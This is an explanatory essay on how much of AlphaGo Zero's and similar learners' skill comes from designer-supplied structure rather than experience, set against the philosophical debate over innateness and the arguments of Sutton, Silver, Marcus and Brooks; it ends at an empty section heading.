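# How much of a tabula rasa learner's competence comes from its designers

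## What a learning system is given before it learns

In artificial intelligence, a tabula rasa (Latin for "blank slate") learner is a system that, according to its makers, begins with no knowledge of its task and learns from experience alone. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier programs began by studying thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned by playing millions of games against itself. After three days, it beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that it had reached superhuman strength "starting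 tabula rasa".

Yet people wrote the rules of Go into the program, chose the layout of its neural network, gave it a method for looking ahead and decided what would count as success. How much of its skill came from those choices, and how much from the games? The same question applies to language models whose makers report training them on no data, and to the claim that a trained system gets its values (what its choices aim at or treat as good) from its data and not from built-in biases.

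### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero's central component is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes gradually. The network takes a board position as input and produces two outputs. The first is a list of probabilities, p, one for each possible move. The second is the position evaluation, v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. DeepMind set the initial weights at random, so both outputs are noise at first.

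The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the present position and steps forward, always choosing the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that keeps the search from settling too early:

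U = k × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. A move with a high P gets early visits. As its visits increase, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on its average evaluation. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for every move on the path there. At the end, the program turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, π.

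Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%, but the lines through A often lead to positions with poor evaluations. The search might then finish with 200 of its 1,600 visits on A and 1,000 on B. The probabilities in π are proportional to visits, so A gets 12.5% and B gets 62.5%. The program chooses its move according to π and stores the position together with π. When the game ends, the scoring rule determines the winner, and each stored position is given a value z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

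Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the evaluation is close to the actual result. The second is small when the network's move probabilities resemble those of the search, and the third penalizes large weights. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone, and the network learns to produce such moves directly. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. A new version of the network was used to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. In the first full run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself.

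While the network's weights are random, the search does little more than average meaningless evaluations. The first information about good and bad play therefore has to come from the scoring of finished games, and it spreads to earlier positions as the evaluations of late positions improve.

DeepMind tracked the program's strength in Elo ratings, a scale of relative skill also used in chess. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead to roughly 90%. A program that plays mostly against related programs can get an inflated rating, so Silver and colleagues tied their scale to human strength by including AlphaGo's matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

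### What the designers supplied

Designer-supplied structure is everything that people fix before or around learning. In AlphaGo Zero, it starts with the rules. The program has a perfect simulator of Go, so it can try any legal move and get the exact resulting board, thousands of times, before it commits to a move. A learner without a simulator would first have to find out what its moves do. The designers also chose Tromp–Taylor scoring for self-play, because the methods human players use give no clear result when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.

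The designers also chose the network's input format, a stack of 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and in the seven previous positions, and eight do the same for the opponent. The last shows which colour is to move. The input includes past positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, so the current position alone does not determine which moves are legal. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also received hand-designed features, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

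The network's architecture, its fixed layout as opposed to its weights, came from image recognition. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means that a filter covering three by three points passes over the whole board with the same weights everywhere. What the network learns about a local pattern in one place therefore carries over to others. The layers are grouped into 20 or 40 blocks, nearly all of which add their input back to their output. The network ends in two branches, one for move probabilities and one for the position evaluation. In DeepMind's own comparisons, such layout choices changed playing strength by hundreds of Elo points.

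The search procedure is the method described above, including the random noise that DeepMind added at the start of each search so that the program would try unlikely moves. The learning rule is gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the training error. The reward measures how well the learner has done. Here it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing for capturing stones or holding a corner. Even this sparse reward reflects a human decision that the program should try to win.

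The designers' tuning is easier to overlook. DeepMind lowered the size of the weight adjustments in steps, from 0.01 to 0.0001, on a schedule fixed in advance. Each run began with random weights, but DeepMind chose the search settings by an automatic optimization that used a network from a preliminary training run. For the 40-day run, it optimized them again using the network from the three-day run.

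Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge in their program under four headings: the rules, the scoring convention, the grid-shaped input, and the fact that Go stays the same game when the board is rotated or reflected. They included an item if it would have to change before the program could learn a different game of the same general type. That test is a sensible way to measure how much knowledge of Go the designers put in, but it leaves out the search, the type of network, the learning rule and most of the tuning, however much the program's strength depends on them. *AlphaGo Zero*, the company's announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), made a similar distinction. It described a network that "knows nothing about the game of Go" working together with "a powerful search algorithm", so only the network was a blank slate. The psychologist Marcus (2018) called the tabula rasa claims overstated.

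### Inductive bias

Even after 4.9 million games, a network has encountered only a tiny fraction of possible Go positions. Its response to a new position depends on how it generalizes, which the games alone do not determine.

Suppose a learner is given the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added part is zero at each point. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Multiplying the added part by a different number gives another curve that fits perfectly, so the three points provide no basis for choosing among these candidates. To predict a value for x = 3, the learner must use something besides the points.

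A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another when both fit its data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice. Mitchell's examples of useful biases include factual knowledge of the subject and two that apply across subjects, a preference for simplicity and analogy with things learned earlier.

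A bias can be a hard limit or a mild preference. Someone fitting a curve might allow only quadratics. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) compares that limit with a softer method, which allows polynomials up to the 15th degree but penalizes higher-degree terms more heavily, so that the curve becomes complicated only where the data require it. Across three test problems and a range of data sizes, the penalized curve matched or beat both the quadratic and the unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial. AlphaGo Zero has both kinds of bias. Its convolutional layers have to use the same filters all over the board. The symmetry of Go is only a preference, because DeepMind added rotated and reflected copies of positions to the training data, which pushes the network toward treating them alike without forcing it to.

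Designers give a learning system some biases without choosing them. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, so something must make them favor the better solutions among all those that fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this an implicit bias, since nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it, and identifies it with a preference for smooth functions or for solutions with small weights. It is hard to decide how much credit the designers should get for this bias, because they supplied it unknowingly.

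No preference is right for every problem. Most people would pick the straight line in the example above, and they would often be correct, but if the wilder curve is the true one, a learner biased toward it will do better. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a preference for low-degree polynomials works very badly even for a function as simple as a staircase, which stays flat for ten units and then jumps by ten.

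### From white paper to nativism and empiricism

Philosophers debated what a learner must start with long before there were learning machines. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, traces the image of the blank slate to Aristotle, who compared the mind to the wax tablets that Greek students smoothed over and reused. Its most famous modern version comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) supposed the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters" and said that all its materials of reason and knowledge come from experience. Locke divided experience into sensation and reflection. Sensation brings in ideas of outside things, such as yellow or cold. Reflection is the mind's notice of its own operations, such as doubting, reasoning and willing. Locke's mind therefore starts without ideas but with the ability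 to perform these operations.

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a point-by-point reply to Locke that dates from 1704, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that to reflect is to attend to what is already within us. He concluded that Locke, by accepting reflection as a source of ideas, had conceded that much in us is innate and perhaps did not really disagree with him. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble. A uniform block contains the figure of Hercules only in the sense that it contains every other figure. If the block has veins that mark out Hercules, it is more inclined to take that shape than others, and Hercules is in a way innate in it, although a sculptor must still work hard to expose and polish the veins. Leibniz thought ideas are innate in us in the same way, as inclinations and dispositions rather than finished thoughts.

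Leibniz compared the mind to veined marble in reply to an objection of Locke's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* explains that Locke thought innate principles either do not exist, since children show no awareness of them, or are only a capacity to learn, which nobody disputes. Veins in marble illustrate a third possibility, because they favour one statue over another without supplying the finished statue. An inductive bias does very nearly the same for a learner.

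Locke's side prevailed for a long time, until the linguist Noam Chomsky revived the dispute in the twentieth century by arguing that children have an innate capacity for grammar. The modern debate is about how minds acquire what they know. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism* (2013), point out that both sides must accept some innate mechanisms, because something must explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't. They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviorist, who explained behaviour by conditioning, is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

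Empiricists and nativists disagree about the character of a mind's starting equipment. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) call this equipment the acquisition base, which consists of all the psychological structures that a mind does not learn and on which its later learning ultimately rests. Empiricists hold that this base is small and mostly domain-general, with a few abilities that work across many kinds of task. Nativists hold that it is rich and includes many domain-specific systems, each for one subject matter, such as faces, language or number. A nativist can therefore believe in learning as firmly as anyone. On a nativist account of faces, people do learn each new face, but they use a system that handles faces rather than objects in general.

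The way squirrels bury nuts supports the nativist view. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised some away from other squirrels and without solid objects to handle. When first given nuts, they went through the full routine of digging, covering and patting, even on a hard floor where they could not make a hole. A general ability to learn from experience can hardly explain this, because the squirrels had no relevant experience.

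Most positions on what is innate lie between two extremes. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain places radical empiricism, with general learning mechanisms working on perception, at one end, and the thesis that the mind consists of many evolved modules, each with its own task, at the other. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke fall in between. Carey attributes three core systems to infants and Spelke attributes six, and both leave a great deal to learning.

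These terms fit machines imperfectly. Most of AlphaGo Zero's starting structure looks domain-general, since gradient descent and convolutional layers work for photographs as well as for Go, and only the four items on DeepMind's list are specific to the game. But a general learning mechanism does not make the whole system general. *The New Associationism* (2026) makes the same point about minds, noting that such a mechanism may still work on innately structured inputs or alongside domain-specific biases. The tree search fits neither label well, because it is far more general than a rule about how to play corners but narrower than gradient descent. Programmers first introduced this kind of search for Go, and Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games in which both players can see everything.

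## The case that the learner finds the competence itself

People who defend the tabula rasa claim agree that AlphaGo Zero's designers built a great deal, but they deny that it was knowledge of Go. In their view, the network, the search and the learning rule are means of acquiring skill, and the skill itself came from the games. The best-known defenders are David Silver, the AlphaGo Zero paper's first author, and Richard Sutton, his former doctoral adviser. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

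### Knowledge as what someone would have to replace

Silver and colleagues count as domain knowledge only what people would have to replace for another game. One example is the rule in earlier Go programs against filling one's own eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group of stones surrounds, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture, so filling one is usually a blunder. The rule would be useless in chess, so it counts as domain knowledge, and DeepMind left it out. AlphaGo Zero had to learn from lost games that filling its own eyes was a bad idea.

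Silver and colleagues single out knowledge drawn from expert data because relying on it limits what a method can do. Expert data is often expensive or unreliable, and for some problems it does not exist. Even good data may limit how well a system can perform if it learns by copying. A method that needs no expert data could, in principle, work on problems where human expertise is lacking.

Before AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, NeuroGo had also learned Go by playing against itself. The layout of its network reflected Go concepts such as territory and the connection of stones. The program reached a weak amateur level. Stronger self-play programs for chess, checkers and backgammon relied on features that their designers had worked out by hand. AlphaGo Zero started with less knowledge of its game than any of these and became far stronger.

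### Stronger without human games

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits of the original match. It had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, whereas DeepMind had trained the older program for several months. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

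The score does not isolate the effect of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different type of network and a simpler search, and either could account for part of the gap. A match against AlphaGo Master isolates that effect better. Master used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind had first trained it on human games and given it hand-designed features. It also kept the older programs' rollouts, fast simulated games that help to judge a position. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days, on 29 million games against itself, beat Master 89–11. This result is consistent with their Elo ratings of 5,185 and 4,858, which imply about 87 wins in 100.

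DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human experts' moves, and it picked the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions. At first it played better than the self-taught network, and it remained better at predicting the moves and results of professional games. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. A network that copies people well also learns their mistakes, which would explain why better prediction did not lead to better play.

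These comparisons show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games or hand-designed features. They cannot show how much the remaining parts contributed, because removing one part measures only that part's contribution.

### One method for three games

If the replacement definition is right, swapping the few items on DeepMind's list should produce a strong player of another game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind's attempt to do this with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return pieces they have captured to the board as their own.

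AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and encoded each game's board and moves accordingly. Because chess and shogi games can end in draws, they also had it estimate the expected result instead of the chance of winning. They dropped the use of symmetry, even for Go, because pawns move only forward and a rotated chessboard is therefore not an equivalent position. Everything else stayed the same across the three games except the amount of random noise in the search and the schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments. DeepMind used this one method to train a separate network for each game.

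The network's architecture is the most interesting thing carried over from Go. Convolutional layers suit Go unusually well, because a local pattern means much the same anywhere on the board and stones affect each other through neighbouring points. They suit chess less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. If AlphaGo Zero had succeeded mainly because its layers matched the rules of Go, the same layers should have performed poorly in chess.

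AlphaZero played Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, both champion programs, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in Go.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games | 13 days |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games.

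Strong players and programmers had hand-built Stockfish's method of judging positions and refined it over many years. Stockfish also examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that its network made up for the smaller search by concentrating on the most promising moves, which would mean that learned knowledge substituted for speed. However, the two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so positions per second are a poor measure of how much computation each one used.

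The Go result supports the more modest conclusion that AlphaZero could do without knowledge of the board's symmetry, though lacking it may have been a disadvantage. AlphaZero played somewhat better than a version of AlphaGo Zero, which had exploited that symmetry, but it used 4,096 positions in each training step, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero. It also did not face the much stronger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days.

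Silver and colleagues treat one algorithm's success in three board games as evidence that it learns without domain-specific knowledge. The evidence is good for games of this type, which have two players, exact rules and no hidden information. But the results provide little evidence of how the method would do where those conditions don't hold.

### Corner sequences and ladders

Go professionals study joseki, established sequences of moves in the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues traced five common ones that appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games during training, although nobody had shown them to the program. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play often, but it later switched to a new variation. By the end, it preferred variants previously unknown to human players. AlphaZero also found common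 human chess openings by itself.

The new variants are perhaps the most direct evidence for this view, because nobody at DeepMind could have put in a sequence that nobody knew. The program also found the familiar sequences professionals play, without any human examples, so those sequences probably reflect something about Go and not just tradition.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. At three hours it chased captures greedily, much as a human beginner does, and by 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. It understood ladders only much later, though human players learn about them in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones while the other keeps extending it to escape, and the chase can zigzag across the whole board. If AlphaGo Zero had been given the usual human knowledge in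 some hidden form, it would presumably have understood ladders early.

Design could still have contributed to the delay. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. This may be why ladders are hard for such a network, in which case its architecture helped to set the order in which it learned.

### What Sutton would have designers supply

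Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes a broader argument from the history of AI. Researchers on games, vision and other problems kept designing systems to work the way they thought their own minds worked. Sutton calls this "ultimately counterproductive", because computers became vastly faster and methods that could use the extra computation worked better. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Sutton writes that modern networks use none of this, only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", such as the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture.

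Even by Sutton's account, some built-in structure remains. He explains more fully what he thinks designers should provide in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with him and his former student Javed. He wants "fancy algorithms", provided that they improve as computation grows, and his two examples are search and learning. AlphaGo Zero's tree search is therefore the sort of thing he thinks people should build, but he thinks they should leave the knowledge of openings and good positions to the learner.

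Sutton said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero made him feel "vindicated", but that the outcome "could have gone either way" because prior knowledge can help. He sees no conflict in principle between starting with knowledge and learning more, but argues that one arises in practice because researchers who are fond of human knowledge tend to neglect learning. In the essay he says that although such knowledge can bring short-term improvements, only the use of computation matters in the long run.

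This makes the bitter lesson a generalization from past research, and its strength depends on how well the pattern holds. It is also hard to refute, because when built-in knowledge still gives better results in some field, a defender can always reply that the long run has not arrived. AlphaZero is unusually valuable to Sutton's case because it clearly beat hand-built programs in chess, where researchers had spent decades building in human knowledge.

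*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, extended the argument. The technology news site The Decoder summarizes the essay as a call to stop building AI on human knowledge and to build systems that act in the world and improve through feedback. Large language models, by contrast, learn mainly from text that people wrote. In Patel's 2025 interview with him on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Sutton said that such models are "mimicking people", whereas reinforcement learning is about working out what to do. He later told Sequoia's hosts that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They gained enormously from computation, but he expects their reliance on a finite supply of human text to hold them back.

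Sutton also told Patel, according to StationLM's transcript, that without a goal there is no right thing to say and so no ground truth. A learner can find out what works by trying things, without being told the answer, but only if there is a goal that defines what counts as working. In Go, the scoring rule defines it. Outside games, somebody has to decide what the reward will measure, because the learner cannot work that out from experience alone.

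### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies trying to extend this approach far beyond board games. Silver left DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. He calls the planned system a "superlearner". Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company, and they describe an ambition rather than a result. Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) that the person training the system would still establish the reward.

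Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. When he announced it, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas", as The Next Web reported in *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. The founders want an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. They eventually want to build a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with today's memory technology, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

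Sutton had already described a design for such an agent, called Oak. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract of his talk at the Canadian research institute, calls for every part of the system to learn continually and for each weight to have its own adjustable learning speed. The agent would also keep creating new concepts in five steps. A robot in a kitchen, for example, might form a feature that registers whether it is holding a cup, then set itself the subtask of making that feature true. Next it would learn how to achieve this, learn a model of what usually follows, and use the model in its plans. People specify the five steps, but the agent has to find the concepts and subtasks itself. Sutton's reason, given on the podcast, is that "no one can say what the right abstractions are", because they depend on the world the agent is in.

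Much of this is still a plan. By Sutton's own estimate, recorded in the blogger galtay's notes on his talk, some parts seemed done, some still needed a network that can learn continually, and for others there were "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Oak Lab's first research post addresses a small piece of the problem. Standard training spreads the correction for each error over all the weights, so a network learns random noise along with real patterns. The lab's method, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals help to predict something and gives credit mainly to those. In the founders' tests, it picked out the real pattern where standard training failed.

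Oak Lab's founders set a standard for learners that AlphaGo Zero does not meet. Sutton and Javed object to synthetic data (training examples generated by a program) because a human expert still has to decide which examples are worth generating. For the same reason, Javed objects to simulators that engineers build and repair, and he thinks agents should learn their own. AlphaGo Zero planned its moves with a perfect simulator that people had written. Sutton acknowledges that games are a special case in which "we know the model", and says the field has no example of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, seems to be a counterexample because it learned the model it planned with, but Javed limited the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered itself. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for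 running out* adds that the objection to synthetic data is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its answers.

The two companies also differ over how much a learner should know at the start. Ineffable's plan excludes pre-training. Javed doesn't object to it as long as the system keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones instead of learning everything again. Sutton resists knowledge that people select and enter by hand, but an earlier robot would have learned what a copied robot starts with.

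### The method is still a design

Designers still play a part in this account. When Sequoia's hosts asked whether Oak Lab hoped to build a single mind that could do everything, Sutton answered that there would be many minds but "a single design". People would choose how the system forms concepts, assigns credit for success and plans. Silver and Hassabis explained that simplifications such as removing hand-made features had helped AlphaGo Zero, but that "the algorithmic change" made it so much more powerful and efficient. They meant the new form of reinforcement learning, in which the search and the network improve each other.

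People invented that change. Under the replacement definition, it adds nothing to the program's knowledge of Go, because it works just as well for chess. Measured by how much the program's strength depends on it, though, it may be one of the largest contributions anyone made, and critics such as Marcus think contributions of this kind should be counted.

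## The case that the designers put the competence in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most detailed case for counting everything AlphaGo Zero's makers built as a contribution to its competence. He thinks the program shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". Marcus is a nativist about the human mind, and he uses "innate" for anything a mind or machine has without learning it, including everything a machine's programmers supplied.

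### A formula with four variables

Marcus proposes thinking of cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms (procedures for doing things), r for innate representational formats (the forms in which a system holds information, such as a grid or a tree), k for innate knowledge, and e for experience. The innate algorithms, formats and knowledge may be domain-specific or domain-general.

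A true blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge and almost no algorithms, perhaps just an operation that adjusts weights in response to rewards. Experience would have to provide the rest. Marcus attributes roughly this view to Locke and to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

No working system can be completely blank. A learner must generalize in some way, and no way is best for every problem, so a (the algorithm) cannot be zero. Marcus cites a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues for the claim that r (the format) cannot be zero either, and adds that the choice of format arguably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

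AlphaGo Zero goes well beyond this minimum. Its tree search counts toward both a and r, because it is both a procedure and a way of storing moves and replies as a branching structure. Marcus puts the board layout and the rules of Go under r, and regards the routine that rotated and reflected positions as a mixture of algorithm and knowledge.

The tree search is central to Marcus's argument. DeepMind's programmers wrote it into AlphaGo Zero, as the makers of nearly every Go program of the previous decade had done with theirs. Self-play improved the network that guides the search but did not change the search method. Marcus therefore sees the program as a hybrid of deep learning and older symbolic AI, in which programs work on explicit structures such as trees. He had already been recommending such hybrids.

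He also mentions that most of the paper's 17 authors knew Go well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, was a four-time European champion. This is weaker evidence, because experts can write a program without putting their expertise into it. A critic needs to point to a component that reflects what they knew. The symmetry routine is such a component, but AlphaZero dropped it and still played superhuman Go.

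Marcus never says what the function f is, and it need not be a sum. If the search is useful only with a good network, and the network learns only from a good search, the skill can't be divided between them. The formula works better as a checklist of things to look for than as a way of measuring them.

### The Atari comparison

To argue that the built-in parts mattered, Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with a system that had fewer of them, a learner DeepMind published in 2015 that played Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible moves of a joystick and fire button.

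| What the designers supplied | Atari learner | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | None | A perfect simulator |
| Input | Screen pixels and score | Grids marking each player's stones |
| Extra training examples based on the game | None | Rotated and reflected positions |
| Looking ahead | None | Monte Carlo tree search |

The Atari learner and AlphaGo Zero both used reinforcement learning and convolutional layers. Marcus reasons that if the Atari learner could not master Go, AlphaGo Zero's success must come partly from its additional structure.

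The argument depends on the assumption that the Atari system would fail at Go, which Marcus considers plausible but had not tested. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the experiment, saw it fail and did not publish the result, but he offers no evidence. Even if the system did fail, we would learn little about which part mattered, because the two systems differ in at least four ways. A better experiment would remove one part of AlphaGo Zero at a time and retrain it.

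Researchers often try many network layouts, formats and settings and publish only the few that work. Readers see the final design but not the human judgment that may have gone into choosing it. Marcus compares this with the unpublished failures that have damaged psychology and medicine, and recommends that machine-learning researchers register their experiments in advance and report negative results.

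### Small kits for narrow tasks

According to Marcus, DeepMind started with a program that played well and then removed as much built-in structure as possible. He accepts this as a legitimate way to find a small set of built-in components, but objects to what people conclude from it. A set that is sufficient for Go, chess and shogi may well be sufficient for similar games, but it should become less useful as tasks become less like these.

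Even other games have different requirements. The poker program DeepStack needed a related but different set of built-in structures, because poker players cannot see each other's cards. In Diplomacy, a player has to form alliances and work out what others intend. Most of the Atari games rewarded short-term tactics, so tree search would have added little. Marcus predicted that a single system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either had alone. When he wrote, DeepMind had not published results for AlphaZero outside board games.

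Marcus thinks AlphaZero was, in one respect, less of a blank slate than a person. It was built with the rules of Go and a board of a fixed size, and nobody is born with either. A human player can move to a smaller board, try to lose on purpose or say whether the position is symmetrical, without learning the game again. Each trained version of AlphaZero could play only one game on one board. Marcus's examples are convincing evidence that people are more flexible, but they don't establish where the program's strength at its one game came from.

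He also doubts that less built-in structure is always better. A young ibex on a cliff cannot safely learn about falling by trial and error. A robot could learn to walk, but it might be more useful if it could already walk when it left the factory.

In a 2017 debate with LeCun, Marcus proposed ten things that designers should build in, including causality and representations of objects, sets, places and paths. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus often points out that LeCun's best-known contribution, the convolutional network, builds in an assumption about images, and that LeCun wrote in 1989 that generalization improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up".

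Marcus admits that his positive case is weaker than his criticism of DeepMind. He knew of no one who had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that would help across a wide range of problems. His list is a research proposal, and the success of tree search in board games supports it only indirectly.

The linguist Hornstein (2018), in *What's innate?*, agrees with nearly all of this but thinks Marcus frames the question badly. If the debate is about how much structure is innate, empiricists start with an advantage, because scientists usually prefer the theory with less machinery. Since both sides accept that some structure is innate, Hornstein would ask instead what kind it is. For AlphaGo Zero, this would mean asking what a tree search or a convolutional layer enables a learner to do, which is easier to investigate than how much is innate in total.

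### Evolution as a kind of learning

Marcus rejects the common reply that evolution is a slower form of learning, which would make animals' innate structure a product of their ancestors' experience. He calls it one of the weakest replies he has heard. If "learning" includes evolution, the word fits the views of everyone from Locke to Chomsky and hides their disagreement without resolving it. A definition that broad could also cover how rock formations get their shapes. In his view, evolution builds prior knowledge into creatures, so it isn't an alternative to prior knowledge.

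He is right that renaming evolution does not change what an individual starts with. But the reply has a fair point about origins, since evolution shows that rich starting structure can arise without a designer. An AI system could in principle get its structure from a similar process.

In an October 2025 essay about animals and language models, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already set much of its brain, while a network that had to learn to control the same body from random weights would just twitch. Researchers are not going to repeat evolution, but they can train a language model to predict an enormous number of documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this stage, pre-training, "our crappy evolution" in the essay, as reposted by MarketNews. It gives the model a starting point for later reinforcement learning.

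Marcus and Karpathy agree that animals do not start blank. Karpathy's comparison also shows how a system can have a rich starting point that nobody programmed by hand. But that starting point comes from people. Karpathy, quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, describes language models as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". In Marcus's terms, what a model gains from pre-training counts as experience when we consider the model's whole history, but it works like innate knowledge for the reinforcement learning that follows.

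### Human work in another place

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote *A Better Lesson* (2019) in reply to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which claims that general methods using more computation win in the long run. Brooks argues that machine learning has moved human effort without removing it. Instead of programming knowledge directly, people now choose a network suited to the problem, work out how to train it and assemble the data. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without this human effort.

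Brooks's main example is convolution, which Sutton accepts as one of the few assumptions left in computer vision. Brooks considers this piece of human design the essence of the method. He estimates that having a network learn it from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks then considers colour constancy, an ability designers had left out. People see a stop sign as red in sunshine and in shade, although the light reaching their eyes is quite different. He thinks the lack of this ability explains why a network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign, which in America is white. A much larger set of labelled pictures might solve the problem, but people would have to collect and label them, and Brooks counts that as building in knowledge just as much as programming colour constancy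 directly.

This last step goes too far, because a person who labels a photograph "stop sign" supplies an answer for one case, and the network still has to find a rule that works for the next photograph. If labelling and programming were the same, it would be hard to explain why one often works better than the other. A reader who commented on Brooks's post wrote that in computer vision, filters that networks learned from data had beaten the ones researchers designed by hand. The reader thought the best systems would always combine learning and hand design, because people can write some constraints into a network but can convey others only through examples.

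Brooks also objects that training needs far more examples than a person does and uses a lot of electricity, and in 2019 he expected slower improvement in computer chips to make these problems worse. These are reasons to prefer more built-in structure, but they aren't evidence about where a trained system's ability comes from. His own "better lesson" is that researchers should consider the total cost of a solution, including the human ingenuity that goes into it.

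### The past-tense network

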